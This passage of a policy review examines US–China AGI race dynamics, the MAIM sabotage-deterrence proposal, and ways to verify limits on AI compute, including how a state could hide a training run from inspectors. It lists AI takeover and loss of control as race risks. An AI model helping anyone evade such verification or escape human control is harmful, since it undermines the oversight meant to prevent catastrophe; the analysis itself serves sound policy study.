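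The prospect of concentrated power may also fail to deter the people who make the decision. A leader who expects to control the superintelligence might see the extra power as a benefit. Legislators, citizens and rival factions have more reason to object to the decision, but they may have no say in it.

### *Against racing to AGI*

The philosophers Leonard Dung and Max Hellrigel-Holderbaum reach a similar conclusion in *Against racing to AGI* but challenge more of the premises. They start from four of the usual ones: AGI is feasible soon, a country that controlled it when rivals did not would gain a decisive strategic advantage, national security depends on who gets that advantage, and a rival is racing or is likely to.

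They begin by granting all four, which gives them a prisoner's dilemma. They then argue against the premises about decisive advantage and about the rival, and change the scores as they go:

| Stage of the argument | Both restrain | Race alone | Both race | Restrain alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The case for racing | 3 | 4 | 2 | 0 |
| After counting the risks of a race | 3 | 4 | 1 | 0 |
| After doubting decisive advantage | 3 | 3 | 1 | 0 |
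| After counting the gains from cooperation | 5 | 3 | 1 | 0 |

The argument about risk does not require rejecting any of the four premises. It covers five risks: a takeover by AI with the wrong goals, misuse of AI that obeys its owner, preventive war, a series of smaller shocks that add up to a collapse, and a gradual handover of power to machines. Solving the technical problem of control would remove only the first. Addressing the others also requires laws, treaties and new institutions, which take time however good AI becomes. Much safety research consists of testing whether a system is too dangerous, which is of little use if its developer feels unable to stop.

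Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum challenge the premise about decisive advantage, pointing out that a country may need to be many generations of AI ahead to dominate, rather than one. Theft and sabotage would make such a lead hard to keep. An intelligence explosion might create that lead, but it would also increase the chance that nobody controlled the result.

Racing is then no longer strictly dominant, but this makes little practical difference. In the third row of the table, racing and restraint both score 3 if the rival shows restraint, and racing scores 1 instead of 0 if the rival races. Racing therefore never does worse, and a government with any doubt about its rival's restraint would still race.

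They dispute the premise that a rival will race, arguing that no AGI race is under way and that racing would make one more likely. A country can also influence its rival through deterrence and cooperation. Cooperation could bring other benefits, such as joint safety research, common testing rules and less military tension. They therefore raise the score for mutual restraint from 3 to 5. Only this change produces a trust dilemma, in which restraint is a government's best choice if it thinks the chance that its rival will also show restraint is more than one in three.

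Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum give this increase less support than it needs. Rivals could share some safety research while still racing, so not all of its value depends on restraint. Inspections and lost business would also reduce the score of 5. On the other hand, they leave out the possibility that human extinction would be far worse than domination by a rival. Including it would lower the scores for racing, which alone might create a trust dilemma. They take no position on whether a country should race if it is certain that its rival will.

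### What leaders would have to believe

How a government responds to AGI depends on which dangers it believes in. *Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) reports that in RAND exercises on how the US government might respond to AGI, participants who thought AGI would give a first-mover advantage favoured a more aggressive response. Karl Mueller, a political scientist who contributed to the collection by Kreps and colleagues, advises the leading country not to exaggerate what AGI could do for its armed forces. He admits that companies looking for investors have an incentive to exaggerate, and that they get more attention than the government.

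*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) models how badly leaders would have to rate a loss of control for a pause to be in their country's interest. In the model, each country either pauses or races, and winning the race carries a 15% risk of catastrophe. For two equally capable enemies who each value a safe win at 1 and a safe defeat at 0, the paper's formulas make a mutual pause stable if leaders score a catastrophe at about −1.6 or worse. Leaders would pause regardless of what their rival did only if they scored it at about −8.9 or worse. These thresholds assume that luck plays only a small part in the race. If it plays a moderate part, they are about −0.8 and −2.2.

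When luck matters little, small differences in capability can undermine a pause. Suppose both governments score a catastrophe at −2. If they are equal in capability, they face a trust dilemma. If one has a lead worth a third of what a racer gains by skipping precautions, the country behind will race whatever the leader does, and the leader will race in response. If the lead is worth more than that entire gain, the leader may pause while the country behind keeps racing. A weaker rival would therefore need a reason to stop trying to catch up, as well as confidence in the leader.

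Roussel and colleagues argue that fear of losing control of AI is growing, and cite opinion polls, the first international AI safety summits and President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI safety. But Trump revoked that order in January 2025 and has since refused to slow AI development. Public concern does not necessarily change how leaders value the possible outcomes.

Leaders might also accept that AI is dangerous and still expect to win safely. Katzke and Futerman give an example in which American leaders see a 10% chance of losing control of their own superintelligence and a 20% chance that China will build one if they don't. If they consider Chinese dominance as bad as human extinction, they will build theirs. The way to change this decision is to lower the 20% estimate, and the United States would need reliable information about China to do that.

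Hostility can change the game even if both sides agree about the risks. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) assumes that governments in an AI arms race care about their capability relative to their rival's, and concludes that they will cut safety to the minimum. Milder rivalry is enough to turn the trust dilemma in the first table into a prisoner's dilemma. If each government subtracts half of its rival's score from its own, mutual restraint is worth 2, while racing alone is still worth 3. The game changes in this way whenever each government subtracts more than a quarter of its rival's score.

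Leaders who thought the danger from AI was small and its benefits large might prefer a race to a mutual pause, and better verification would not change their minds. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) describes a game in which, leaving aside the risk of catastrophe, two reckless players earn 2 each per round and two careful players earn 1 each. Careful play is better for both overall only once that risk can reach about 13%.

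In *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, Root (2026) starts from a prisoner's dilemma between the United States and China. He finds that the two countries would end up sabotaging each other, although cooperation would bring the most economic growth.

### Telling dangerous projects from civilian ones

Arms control works best when inspectors can tell a banned activity from a permitted one, and when the banned technology is not widely used across the economy and the armed forces. Otherwise, inspectors have to look at so much that they learn other secrets. Katzke and Futerman take this reasoning from the political scientists Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe. They accept that it rules out a treaty on AI in general, but they think a superintelligence project would be different. The project would need the largest data centres, which are hard to hide, and no economy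 depends on superintelligence yet, because it doesn't exist. A government could also train it on separate computers from those that run military AI, so that inspectors would see little beyond the project itself.

Vaynman and Volpe are more pessimistic in their chapter for Kreps and colleagues. They place AI in a "dead zone" for arms control, where military and civilian uses look almost the same and the technology is spreading through both sectors. Their argument does not directly contradict Katzke and Futerman, who want to separate the largest training projects from all other AI, whether military or civilian.

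But that distinction is also unclear. The companies closest to building superintelligence also sell general-purpose models, which they train in very large data centres. An observer cannot tell from a data centre's size whether the next model is meant to answer customers' questions or to automate AI research, and it may well do both. Katzke and Futerman acknowledge that control would become harder if developers could spread training across many sites or needed much less compute.

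Inspectors could probably enforce a limit on the size of training runs more easily than a limit on their purpose, but a size limit would also block some valuable commercial models. If the lost business reduced the value of mutual restraint in the first table from 4 to below 3, racing alone would become the better choice again.

Governments can deliberately make the distinction clearer. Vaynman and Volpe suggest that military AI could use distinct hardware or safety protocols. By the same reasoning, governments could allow the largest training runs and automated AI research only at registered sites. Such work anywhere else would then be a violation whatever its purpose, though inspectors would still have to find it.

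### More than two parties

Each additional competitor makes it harder to trust that everyone will hold back. Suppose a government will hold back only if it is more than two-thirds confident that all its rivals will too. With five rivals that decide independently, it would need to be about 92% confident in each. Roussel and colleagues also expect that more competitors would leave less room for a pause.

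For now, few countries have enough compute to compete in building advanced AI, so the United States and China could begin mutual restraint without the rest. They could leave out a country that is years behind for a while, but not indefinitely if the cost of building advanced AI keeps falling. Each government can also reduce the number of independent competitors by legally requiring its own companies to comply.

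A government's leaders can have different interests from the country as a whole. Roussel and colleagues note that an American president and the ruling party also have to think about elections every four years. A president might value a visible lead before the next election more than a lower risk of disaster ten years later, even if most of the country would choose the lower risk.

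## Deterrence by the threat of sabotage

Catching a cheat helps a country only if it can still respond. In the simple games above, its only response was to start racing too, and by then it might be too late. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (March 2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang describe another response, sabotaging the rival's project before it succeeds. They call the resulting standoff Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after mutual assured destruction, the nuclear standoff of the Cold War. Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, a research and advocacy organisation. Schmidt used to run Google, and Wang ran Scale AI, which supplies training data to AI developers, at the time.

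### What MAIM proposes

MAIM would deter states from trying to gain sole control of superintelligence. China, for example, would have reason to fear an American attempt, because the United States could dominate China if it succeeded, and the AI might endanger everyone if it went wrong. China would therefore threaten to disable the project. The United States would make the same threat against any Chinese attempt, and ideally neither country would make one.

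The main trigger for sabotage would be an "intelligence recursion", in which many AI systems design their successors without human researchers. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, distinguish this from today's research, in which AI assists people.

A state would respond first with spying and covert interference with training runs. It could escalate to open cyberattacks, then to physical attacks on data centres, and finally to attacks on targets unrelated to AI. Starting with the mildest measures would give the rival a chance to stop before anyone died.

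Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang expect states to threaten to sabotage each other's AI projects whether or not anyone recommends it, but they think governments could make the standoff safer. They recommend that governments tell each other which projects they would attack, build data centres far from cities so that an attack would kill fewer people, and eventually let each other inspect data centres. They also advise governments against suddenly protecting their AI projects from sabotage, because a rival could take this for the start of a bid for dominance.

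Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang reject a Manhattan Project for AGI because it depends on rivals tolerating it. The project would need enormous data centres, which satellites can see, and China would have strong reasons to infiltrate or attack them. Katzke and Futerman treat the danger of such an attack as a reason not to race. The three agree, but they also want to use that danger to keep the peace.

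The plan still leaves a lot of room for competition. The United States would make more of its own AI chips, so that a war over Taiwan could not cut off its supply, and its companies and armed forces would adopt AI widely. To prevent proliferation, governments would track advanced chips and keep the weights of dangerous models away from terrorists.

Preventing theft can conflict with deterrence, because security good enough to stop every thief would also stop a rival government from watching or sabotaging a project. In *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, the AI policy researcher Oscar Delaney therefore suggests that anyone who prefers MAIM to an American race should not seek the highest level of cybersecurity. Aschenbrenner does want that level, because he fears that China will steal the model weights.

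### How it differs from nuclear deterrence

Nuclear deterrence depends on retaliation: if both sides have a secure second strike, neither gains by shooting first. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) expresses this as a formula. Let π be the chance that a first strike prevents retaliation, *D* the damage that retaliation would otherwise do, and *I* the cost of the attack. A first strike is worthwhile only if success is worth more than

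(*I* + (1 − π) × *D*) / π.

Suppose retaliation would do 100 units of damage, a first strike has a 5% chance of preventing it, and the cost of the attack is negligible. The strike would be worthwhile only if success were worth more than 1,900 units, or 19 times the damage from retaliation, and hardly any gain is that large.

The same formula suggests why sabotage is a weaker deterrent. Let π now be the chance that a bid for superintelligence survives sabotage, and *D* what the bidder loses if the bid fails. If π is 50% and the bidder would lose only data centres worth 10, the bid is worthwhile whenever dominance is worth more than 10. The threat of a wider war in which the bidder would lose 100 raises this threshold to 100, still far below 1,900.

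Retaliation would also come too late. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* assumes that the first country to control AGI would dominate the others so completely that none could punish it. Mazarr, in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, argues that MAIM therefore reverses the logic of the Cold War. Nuclear peace depended on neither side being able to carry out a successful first strike, whereas MAIM requires both sides to be ready to strike first.

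Hendrycks and Khoja reply that critics are judging MAIM by the wrong standard, because it works by prevention and so needs neither retaliation nor certainty about who carried out an attack. They add that nuclear deterrence has worked even though reality never quite matched the theory. Strategists disagree about how reassuring that record is. Ford (2026) describes a long-standing divide between those who think stable nuclear deterrence is fairly easy to achieve and those who think it is difficult.

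Prevention counts as deterrence only if it changes a rival's mind. The rival has to know what it must not do, expect to get caught, believe the threat, and expect to be better off if it complies.

| What deterrence needs | Nuclear weapons | AI projects |
|---|---|---|
| A clear red line | A nuclear attack | Fully automated AI research, which may arrive by degrees |
| A way to see the line crossed | Satellites and radar detect missile launches | Spies have to work out what a data centre is doing |
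| A credible threat | Hidden submarines can retaliate | Sabotage may only delay the project and could start a war |
| Safety for those who hold back | Neither side gains from attacking the other | A country that stops may fall behind or suffer sabotage anyway |

### Where to draw the line

AI research is becoming automated gradually, with people doing less of the work in each generation. A company could go from 80% automation to 90% and then to 99% without taking any single step that seemed to justify a war.

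Wildeford and Delaney, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, call this a "salami slicing" problem, because a country could cross the line in small steps. *Refining MAIM* (2025), written by David Abecassis for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, adds that a developer could cross the line without aiming to. A model that is better at programming is usually better at AI research too. Developers can also make a model much more capable after its initial training, so a test it passes in March may be a poor guide to what it can do in September.

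Hendrycks and Khoja answer that a vague line can still deter. American generals have said that a destructive enough cyberattack on critical infrastructure could bring a nuclear response. They have never specified how destructive it would have to be, but no rival has tested the threat by shutting down the American power grid. Delaney's review includes the similar case of Russian aircraft near NATO countries. Nobody has defined what would get one shot down, but Russia would probably be bolder if it knew that none ever would be.

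These examples involve acts that a country can easily avoid. Russia can keep its aircraft well away from the border, but an AI company could avoid automated research only by giving up better programming models, which are among its most valuable products. Vague limits would therefore either stop a lot of ordinary business or, more likely, lead companies to carry on despite the risk.

The line may also come too late to prevent the disaster. Abecassis thinks an intelligence explosion could be over before a rival had identified it and responded. Hendrycks and Khoja say that most projections allow months or years. If Abecassis is right, states would need to agree on an earlier line. Hendrycks and Khoja accept that states could do this if they had good enough information about each other.

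### Whether a rival could see it

In *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025), the political scientist Jason Ross Arnold doubts that governments have such information. (Hendrycks edits AI Frontiers, which published both Arnold's criticism and the reply to it.) Counts of chips and data centres do not measure progress in algorithms. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a model that cost far less to develop than its American rivals, and senior officials from the Biden and Trump administrations said it had surprised them.

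Arnold also points out that at least a dozen American laboratories are developing frontier models, some at several sites. Chinese laboratories are harder to infiltrate, though many publish their models. Spying is also dangerous, because an agent who copies an algorithm to find out how advanced it is can take it home and use it. A country that is ahead has a reason to pretend to be behind.

Mistakes in either direction could be disastrous. If the United States missed a Chinese breakthrough, it might not get another chance to respond. But if it saw China stockpiling chips for a national cloud computing service and mistook this for a bid for superintelligence, it might attack a harmless project.

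A false alarm in spring 2026 shows how AI could add to the confusion. *AI Almost Started a U.S.–China War* (Biddle, 2026) relays a CNN story that an American military analyst used a language model to produce an intelligence report, which falsely claimed that a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying parts for a nuclear weapons programme. American forces quickly prepared to intercept the ship by force. Stopping one ship would not necessarily have led to war, despite the paper's title. But a similar false claim about a data centre could be harder to catch, because its contents are much harder to check than a ship.

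Hendrycks and Khoja respond that poor information would make a contest over superintelligence dangerous even without MAIM, and that intelligence agencies would still spy on rival AI projects and prepare to disrupt them. That is true, but a policy of attacking on suspicion could make the danger worse. In *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*, a commentary for the research organisation RAND, Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025) warn of a "hair-trigger balance of AI terror" in which each side studies the other with near-paranoid intensity.

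The proposed remedy is to use the threat of sabotage to obtain inspections. Abecassis finds this circular, because a state that cannot see a dangerous project does not know what to threaten, but needs a credible threat to be allowed to inspect it. It could instead threaten ordinary data centres or targets unrelated to AI, but the other side would probably call that blackmail. Inspections that both sides accepted in exchange for something would avoid the problem.

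### Whether the threat is credible

Hendrycks and Khoja think that sabotage would be relatively easy at present. The largest data centres are expensive, give off a lot of heat and are hard to put underground. Security at most laboratories is poor, and protecting everything would take time and money that a country in a race could hardly spare.

The RAND authors are unconvinced because, in Mazarr's summary, neither country could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without using nuclear weapons. Abecassis adds that a developer can resume a disrupted training run from a saved copy. Even Stuxnet, the computer worm he cites as a successful cyberattack, probably affected only 11% of the centrifuges it could have reached in Iran's nuclear programme. In the war games he has seen, which he acknowledges are a small sample, the United States and China often sabotage each other's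 AI projects, slowing them down but never stopping them.

Delay might be enough, however. If Chinese sabotage set American projects back by six months, it could erase the lead of several months that Anthropic estimates they have. But this works only if China keeps advancing in the meantime, and its sabotage would then look more like an attempt to win than self-defence, which would give the United States strong reason to sabotage Chinese projects in return.

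A state must also be willing to carry out its threat. Wildeford and Delaney note that the American nuclear policy review of 2018 left open a nuclear response to a sufficiently damaging cyberattack, so Chinese leaders might prefer some risk of American dominance to some risk of nuclear war. Bombing a data centre is also an act of war, and it would be a response to training a model, which is normal business.

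Hendrycks and Khoja expect this view to change as officials learn what superintelligence could do. They point out that mutual assured destruction would have sounded absurd in 1930, and they compare MAIM to American action against Iran's nuclear programme. But Iran had no nuclear weapons to retaliate with. A closer precedent may be China in 1963 and 1964, when American officials considered attacking its nuclear sites before it could build a bomb. They decided against it, even though the United States was much stronger than China and they could roughly foresee China's progress. China tested its first bomb in October 1964.

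*Against racing to AGI*, which favours deterrence over racing, warns that AI may eventually improve defences enough to make covert sabotage and cyberattacks impractical. States could then threaten only missile strikes, which would be dangerously unstable. This is why Hendrycks and his co-authors want AI projects to remain vulnerable.

Other RAND researchers recommend the reverse. Mazarr proposes hiding, dispersing and protecting American AI infrastructure so that nobody could expect to disable it in a surprise attack. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) similarly argues that the United States should make its AI industry more resilient and prepare to counter whatever weapons a rival's AI produces, without trying to win a race to AGI or restricting the pace of progress.

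Which advice is better depends mostly on how superintelligence arrives. Mazarr expects it to come through many small steps, at different times in different fields, so that no country gets a sudden chance to dominate. If so, well-protected data centres remove a reason to attack and do little harm. But if a country could leap ahead in a few months, the same protection would keep its rivals, the only people with a reason to stop the project, from sabotaging it.

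### Whether holding back is safe

A threat works only if a country is better off giving in than defying it. Rehman and colleagues argue that MAIM fails this test because a country loses its AI project either way, so stopping the project leaves it essentially no better off than having it sabotaged.

A country that stops a destabilising AI project keeps its data centres, its researchers and its ordinary AI business, and it avoids the risk of war. But it needs to believe that its rival will leave the rest of its AI industry alone and won't use the pause to take the lead. In TIME's *The Nuclear-Level Risk of Superintelligent AI*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang urge the United States to make clear that it will retaliate against a rival's destabilising project, and to expand its ability to carry out cyberattacks. Chinese leaders would want to know whether the same rule applied to American companies.

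One argument in Delaney's review is that a China worried enough to sabotage American projects would probably also accept limits on its own projects, and that sabotage without such limits would probably provoke escalation. Mazarr suggests that the two countries formally promise not to attack each other's AI programmes, though he admits that they trust each other too little for promises to be enough. A narrower promise to leave alone any project below an agreed line would be easier to believe, because each side could still respond if the other crossed the line. But the two countries would have to agree on how to tell when a project had crossed it.

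### An ambiguous warning

Suppose Chinese intelligence notices that an American AI company has stopped taking new customers, moved most of its computing power to an internal project and told its senior researchers to stop publishing. The company might be a few months from an intelligence explosion, or it might be training an ordinary new model and hiding the details from competitors.

Analysts in Beijing would need to ask how often such signs have an innocent explanation. Suppose they had put the chance of an imminent explosion at 5%, and that signs like these would appear in 90% of real cases and 10% of innocent ones. The signs would raise the chance to about 32%, so about two in three such alarms would be false.

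Whether to attack then depends on some very uncertain guesses. Suppose Chinese leaders count American dominance as a loss of 100, expect an intelligence explosion to lead to it, and think sabotage has a 50% chance of preventing it. An attack would reduce their expected loss by 16. Suppose also that a war would be three times as bad as American dominance. If an attack has a 10% chance of starting a war, the expected loss from war is 30, so they should hold back. If the chance is 5%, the expected loss is 15 and by this reckoning they should attack, but no intelligence agency could reliably tell a 5% chance from a 10% one.

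Unless the explosion seems only days away, Beijing should first look for evidence from unrelated sources and make sure that nobody has fabricated what it already has. Rendall and colleagues warn that AGI could make large-scale deception easier, including by third parties, and a country that wanted the two powers to fight might forge signs like these. Beijing should also ask Washington privately what the company is doing and explain what evidence would settle the matter.

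Washington may not know whether Beijing's fears are justified, since the project belongs to a private company. It should find out, and have the company suspend any fully automated research while the two governments talk. If the fears are unfounded, it should show Beijing evidence that would be hard to fake. It should not move the work to a better-protected site in the meantime, because Beijing would probably take that as confirmation.

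A crisis could escalate before either government had decided to fight. American engineers might find Chinese spying software in the company's network and mistake it for the start of an attack. If they found real sabotage, officials might fear that military networks were next. Or Washington might realise how frightened Beijing was and strike first to protect the project. In AI Frontiers, Arnold describes this last danger as a spiral in which each side attacks because it expects the other to.

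An inspection could make the decision much easier. Suppose inspectors would recognise an explosion 90% of the time and raise a false alarm 2% of the time. If they found nothing, the chance of an explosion would fall from 32% to about 5%. Sabotage would then prevent an average loss to China of only about 2, far less than the loss China would expect from the sabotage itself in either example. If the inspectors did find something, the chance would rise to about 96%, and Beijing could take their findings to Washington and demand a halt before resorting to force.

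### Deterrence with and without verification

In his review, Delaney estimates how likely MAIM is to correctly describe what states will do. He gives a 70% chance that China would expect to lose nearly all its power if only the United States had superintelligence. If China did expect this, he gives a 60% chance that its attacks would delay American AI by at least six months and, if they did, a 60% chance that the United States would back down rather than risk a world war. Multiplying these gives about a 25% chance that MAIM is correct. The estimates are one person's guesses, but even 80% for each step would give only about 51%.

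Deterrence could still be useful without an agreement. Fear of sabotage might discourage a government from openly announcing a crash programme, and actual sabotage might delay the programme by some months. But a secret programme, or a commercial one that gradually crosses the threshold, is much harder to deter, and a mistaken attack could start the war that the threat was supposed to prevent. Delaney thinks verification is crucial to whether a MAIM standoff could last for years. Hendrycks and Khoja largely agree, saying that its more stable forms include verification and enforcement.

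They also argue that states will not rush to accept inspections without a strong reason, and that fear of sabotage could be one. That fear could persuade them, but it might instead lead a government to hide its data centres. Governments are more likely to accept inspections that also protect their permitted projects from attack. Sabotage would then be a last resort against a country that broke an agreement or refused inspections.

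An agreement could also draw its red line at something easier to observe than fully automated research. Abecassis suggests limiting advanced chip factories or the concentration of computing power in data centres. A rival could then spot a violation much earlier, while there was still time to respond without missiles. But such limits would also hold back AI that nobody considers dangerous, and both countries would have to decide that the extra safety was worth it.

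## How rivals could verify each other's restraint

A limit on chips or data centres is useful only if each side can check that the other is keeping to it. Under almost any agreement to slow AI down, each government would want to know how many advanced chips the other has, where they are, what they are being used for, and whether anyone is continuing banned research. The research is the hardest of these to detect, because researchers can carry new ideas in their heads.

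*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) surveyed possible verification methods for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. It concluded that most needed years of development, but that inspectors with enough access could often do the same job. For example, secure chips might one day prove their location remotely, but until then inspectors can check it in person. Verification therefore depends heavily on how much access each government would allow.

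### Counting the chips

The simplest method needs no new technology. Each government declares its data centres and the AI chips in them, inspectors check a random sample, and cameras watch the racks between visits. Suppose a country declares 100,000 chips but has secretly moved 2% of them elsewhere. A random check of 200 would have a 98% chance of finding at least one missing. Scher and Thiergart thought governments could set up a registry of chips and their owners in less than a year.

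This check cannot reveal chips that a government never declared. To find those, inspectors would count the chips that factories had made and compare the total with the declarations. Only a few companies matter. TSMC in Taiwan makes almost all of the most advanced processors, three companies make high-bandwidth memory, and ASML in the Netherlands is the only maker of the machines that print the finest circuits.

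Public accounts of who owns the world's leading AI chips still have large gaps. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) note in *How to Catch a GPU* that Epoch AI traced 15.7 million of the 20.2 million chips to the companies that own them. It attributed another 1.1 million to China and about 3.4 million to a mixture of small and unknown owners. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that investigators could trace much of this last group, which would leave around a million chips unaccounted for, enough for 100 hidden data centres of 10,000 chips each.

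New chips are easier to track, because inspectors could record each one as it left the factory. Every month without such a record adds to the number of chips that someone would later have to find, so there is a good case for starting one before any agreement exists. China would also have to open its chip factories to inspectors, which will matter more as Huawei's output grows.

A chip could also report its own location. Servers in known places would send the chip a signal and time its reply. Because no signal travels faster than light, a reply within a thousandth of a second would prove the chip was less than 150 kilometres away. The chip would sign its reply with a secret key, and anyone who extracted the key could make another device answer in its place. In late 2024 Scher and Thiergart thought chips secure enough to resist a government were at least two years away. In August 2026 IFP still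 considered none of the technical methods mature.

### Looking for hidden data centres

Satellites are best at detecting large data centres. According to Koopmanschap and Barten, a data centre with 10,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips draws about 10 megawatts (MW) of power and has to get rid of the same amount of heat. The building may cover only 2,000 square metres, and it stands out because few buildings that small have large cooling towers. One automated classifier recognised every data centre above 10 MW in its test images but missed all four of the smaller ones.

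A data centre a tenth of that size can use the same kind of cooling equipment as a hospital or supermarket, and 100 H100s fit in a shipping container. Electricity records have similar limits. An AI data centre can draw a steady load day and night, but so can paper mills, smelters and cryptocurrency mines. If power companies cooperate, inspectors can use their records to choose which places to visit, but the records seldom show that a site is running AI.

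Scher and Thiergart would therefore rely mainly on tracking chips and use searches for secret sites as a supplement. Tracking also narrows the search, because if every new chip goes to a monitored site, inspectors have to look only for chips made before the agreement.

### Checking what the chips are doing

Inspectors who know where the chips are must still determine whether those chips are training a forbidden model or answering customers' questions. One way to check is to repeat parts of the training. During training, the developer regularly saves a copy of the model, records which data came next, and gives inspectors a digital fingerprint of each record, a short code that would no longer match if anyone later altered the record. The inspectors then pick some stretches of the run at random, redo the calculations and compare the results. If the developer had faked 5% of the stretches, rechecking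 50 would have about a 92% chance of catching at least one fake.

This confirms that the declared run took place, but the same chips might also have done other work, so inspectors would account for their time too. A data centre with 10,000 chips has 7.2 million chip-hours available in a 30-day month. Suppose inspectors can explain 6.9 million of them. An H100 running at 40% of its top speed performs about 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second, so the chips could have performed about 4 × 10²³ operations in the missing 300,000 hours. By outside estimates, training GPT-4 took nearly 50 times as many.

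The operator could still exaggerate how long its permitted work took. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes devices that could provide independent evidence. Network taps copy the data that chips exchange, and power meters show how hard the chips are working. Some versions could fit onto existing equipment. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) describes how to record all data entering and leaving a cluster without needing a processor that both sides trust. It covers only declared clusters, not hidden chips.

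Inspectors also need somewhere to redo the calculations, and neither country would send its code and data to the other's computers. Baker and colleagues propose small clusters that both sides can secure, but they list building these as work still to be done. They expect that a determined government could get around the technical methods until researchers improve them substantially.

A blunter option is to make some chips unsuitable for large training runs. Chips that train a model together have to exchange huge amounts of data, while a model answering questions sends out little more than text. Scher and Thiergart suggest putting chips in blocks of, say, 128, with fast links inside each block and very slow links to the outside. This would need only small changes to existing technology, and inspectors would not have to see any code. But it would not stop AI systems from doing AI research, because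 a model that writes research code for its developer uses chips in much the same way as one that serves customers.

### Detecting banned research

Some AI research needs so little computing power that rivals could struggle to detect it. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) cites a study of the algorithmic innovations in Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. Developers had found about half of them with less computing power than eight H100 chips provide, and Scher knows of no method that could reliably find every cluster of that size. However, many ideas that work in small experiments fail in large ones, so researchers who wanted to advance the frontier would usually need more chips and would be easier to detect.

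It may be easier to track the researchers. Scher thinks perhaps tens of thousands of people have the skills to contribute meaningfully to frontier research, and guesses that a legal ban would cut that research to between 1% and 10% of its earlier level. Inspectors could interview the people most likely to continue, place auditors in their companies and use AI to screen their code. They could also require employees from different divisions to sign statements that no banned research was under way.

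Whistleblowers could reveal a project that inspectors did not know existed. Scher suggests a programme like that of the US Securities and Exchange Commission, which pays informants 10% to 30% of the penalties it collects and has paid out more than $2 billion since 2010. An agreement could also promise asylum to informants and their families.

Nobody knows how well a whistleblower programme would work against a government. An engineer who exposed a secret Chinese state project would probably face a greater risk than one who exposed an American company, so the programme might uncover more American violations than Chinese ones. Automation would also make whistleblowing less effective, because a secret project would employ fewer people who might report it. But inspectors could monitor AI systems that do research far more closely than anyone would accept for human researchers.

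| Method | What it can show | What the inspected side gives up | Readiness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip registry and site visits | Declared chips are where they should be | Access to buildings, but not code | Usable now |
| Factory and sales records | How many chips exist and who bought them | Commercial records | Usable now, with gaps |
| Satellites and power records | Large undeclared data centres | Little for satellites, more for power records | Usable now for large sites |
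| Rechecking training records | A declared run took place as described | Code and data, unless a trusted cluster protects them | In trials |
| Network taps and power meters | Known chips did no undeclared work | Some data about computations | In trials |
| Security features on chips | Location and use of each chip | Little, if they work as planned | Not secure enough |
| Interviews and whistleblowers | Secret sites and banned research | Control over what staff disclose | Usable now, effect uncertain |
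| Inspectors inside AI companies | Most activity at known companies | Many trade secrets | Possible now, if governments agree |

### A hidden training run

Suppose a country has agreed to stop large training runs but secretly begins one of 10²⁶ operations, about five times the estimate for GPT-4. If its chips run at 40% of their top speed, it has these choices:

| H100s | Power for the site | Time needed |
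|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 100 MW | 29 days |
| 10,000 | 10 MW | 290 days |
| 1,000 | 1 MW | 8 years |
| 100 | 0.1 MW | 79 years |

With 1,000 chips or fewer, the run would take too long to be much use. A country that wanted results within a year without building anything enormous might choose about 10,000.

Today's chip accounts would probably miss 10,000 undeclared chips, because that is only 0.05% of the world's stock and 1% of the million that may be unaccounted for. If a complete registry already existed, a country would have to take the chips from monitored sites, where cameras and sample checks would probably reveal the loss. Network taps and rechecked records would not help, since they cover only declared chips.

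Satellites would have a good chance of finding an ordinary building of this size, but they might miss one that the country had gone to some trouble to disguise. Koopmanschap and Barten think that, with such disguise, nobody could rule out hidden sites of 10,000 or even 100,000 H100s, though the larger ones would be difficult to hide. Power records might put the site on a list with hundreds of others.

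The project's own staff could be a greater danger to its secrecy. If 200 people knew about the run and each had a 1% chance of reporting it, the chance of at least one report would be 87%. If fear reduced each person's chance to 0.1%, the chance of at least one report would fall to 18%.

Combining several weak methods can make detection much more likely. If satellites had a 50% chance of finding the site, chip accounts 20% and informants 18%, and these chances were independent, there would be a 67% chance that at least one method would succeed. That could be enough to deter a government that would lose its gains if caught. A rival that thought one hidden project could decide everything might still find a 33% chance of missing it intolerable, especially as inspectors would need to find it within the 290 days.

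Better algorithms would make the search harder. If each year they halved the computing needed for the same result, after three years 1,250 H100s could do the job in 290 days with little more than 1 MW. Newer chips do more work per unit of electricity, so they would need even less power.

A programme that kept up with an open race would be much harder to hide. IFP cites a projection that a single training run could draw between 4 and 14 gigawatts by 2030, and even the lower figure is 400 times the power of the hidden site in the example. Verification could therefore probably stop a rival from secretly continuing at full speed, but slower secret progress would be much harder to rule out.

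### When inspection exposes too much

The political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman argued in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (2020) that inspection is the main obstacle to arms control. A country has to reveal enough to show that it isn't cheating, but not so much that its rival learns how to defeat it. Sometimes any inspection thorough enough to reassure the rival would reveal more than the country can safely share, so no agreement is possible even if both sides would prefer restraint.

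After the 1991 Gulf War, inspectors needed access to sensitive sites in Iraq to establish whether Saddam Hussein had given up his banned weapons. The same access could help the United States find and attack the forces that kept him in power.

In AI, an inspector might learn an algorithm, find a way to steal model weights, or see how best to sabotage a data centre. The leading country has more to lose from this. This is partly why Vaynman and Tristan Volpe, in their chapter for Kreps and colleagues, place AI in a "dead zone" for arms control.

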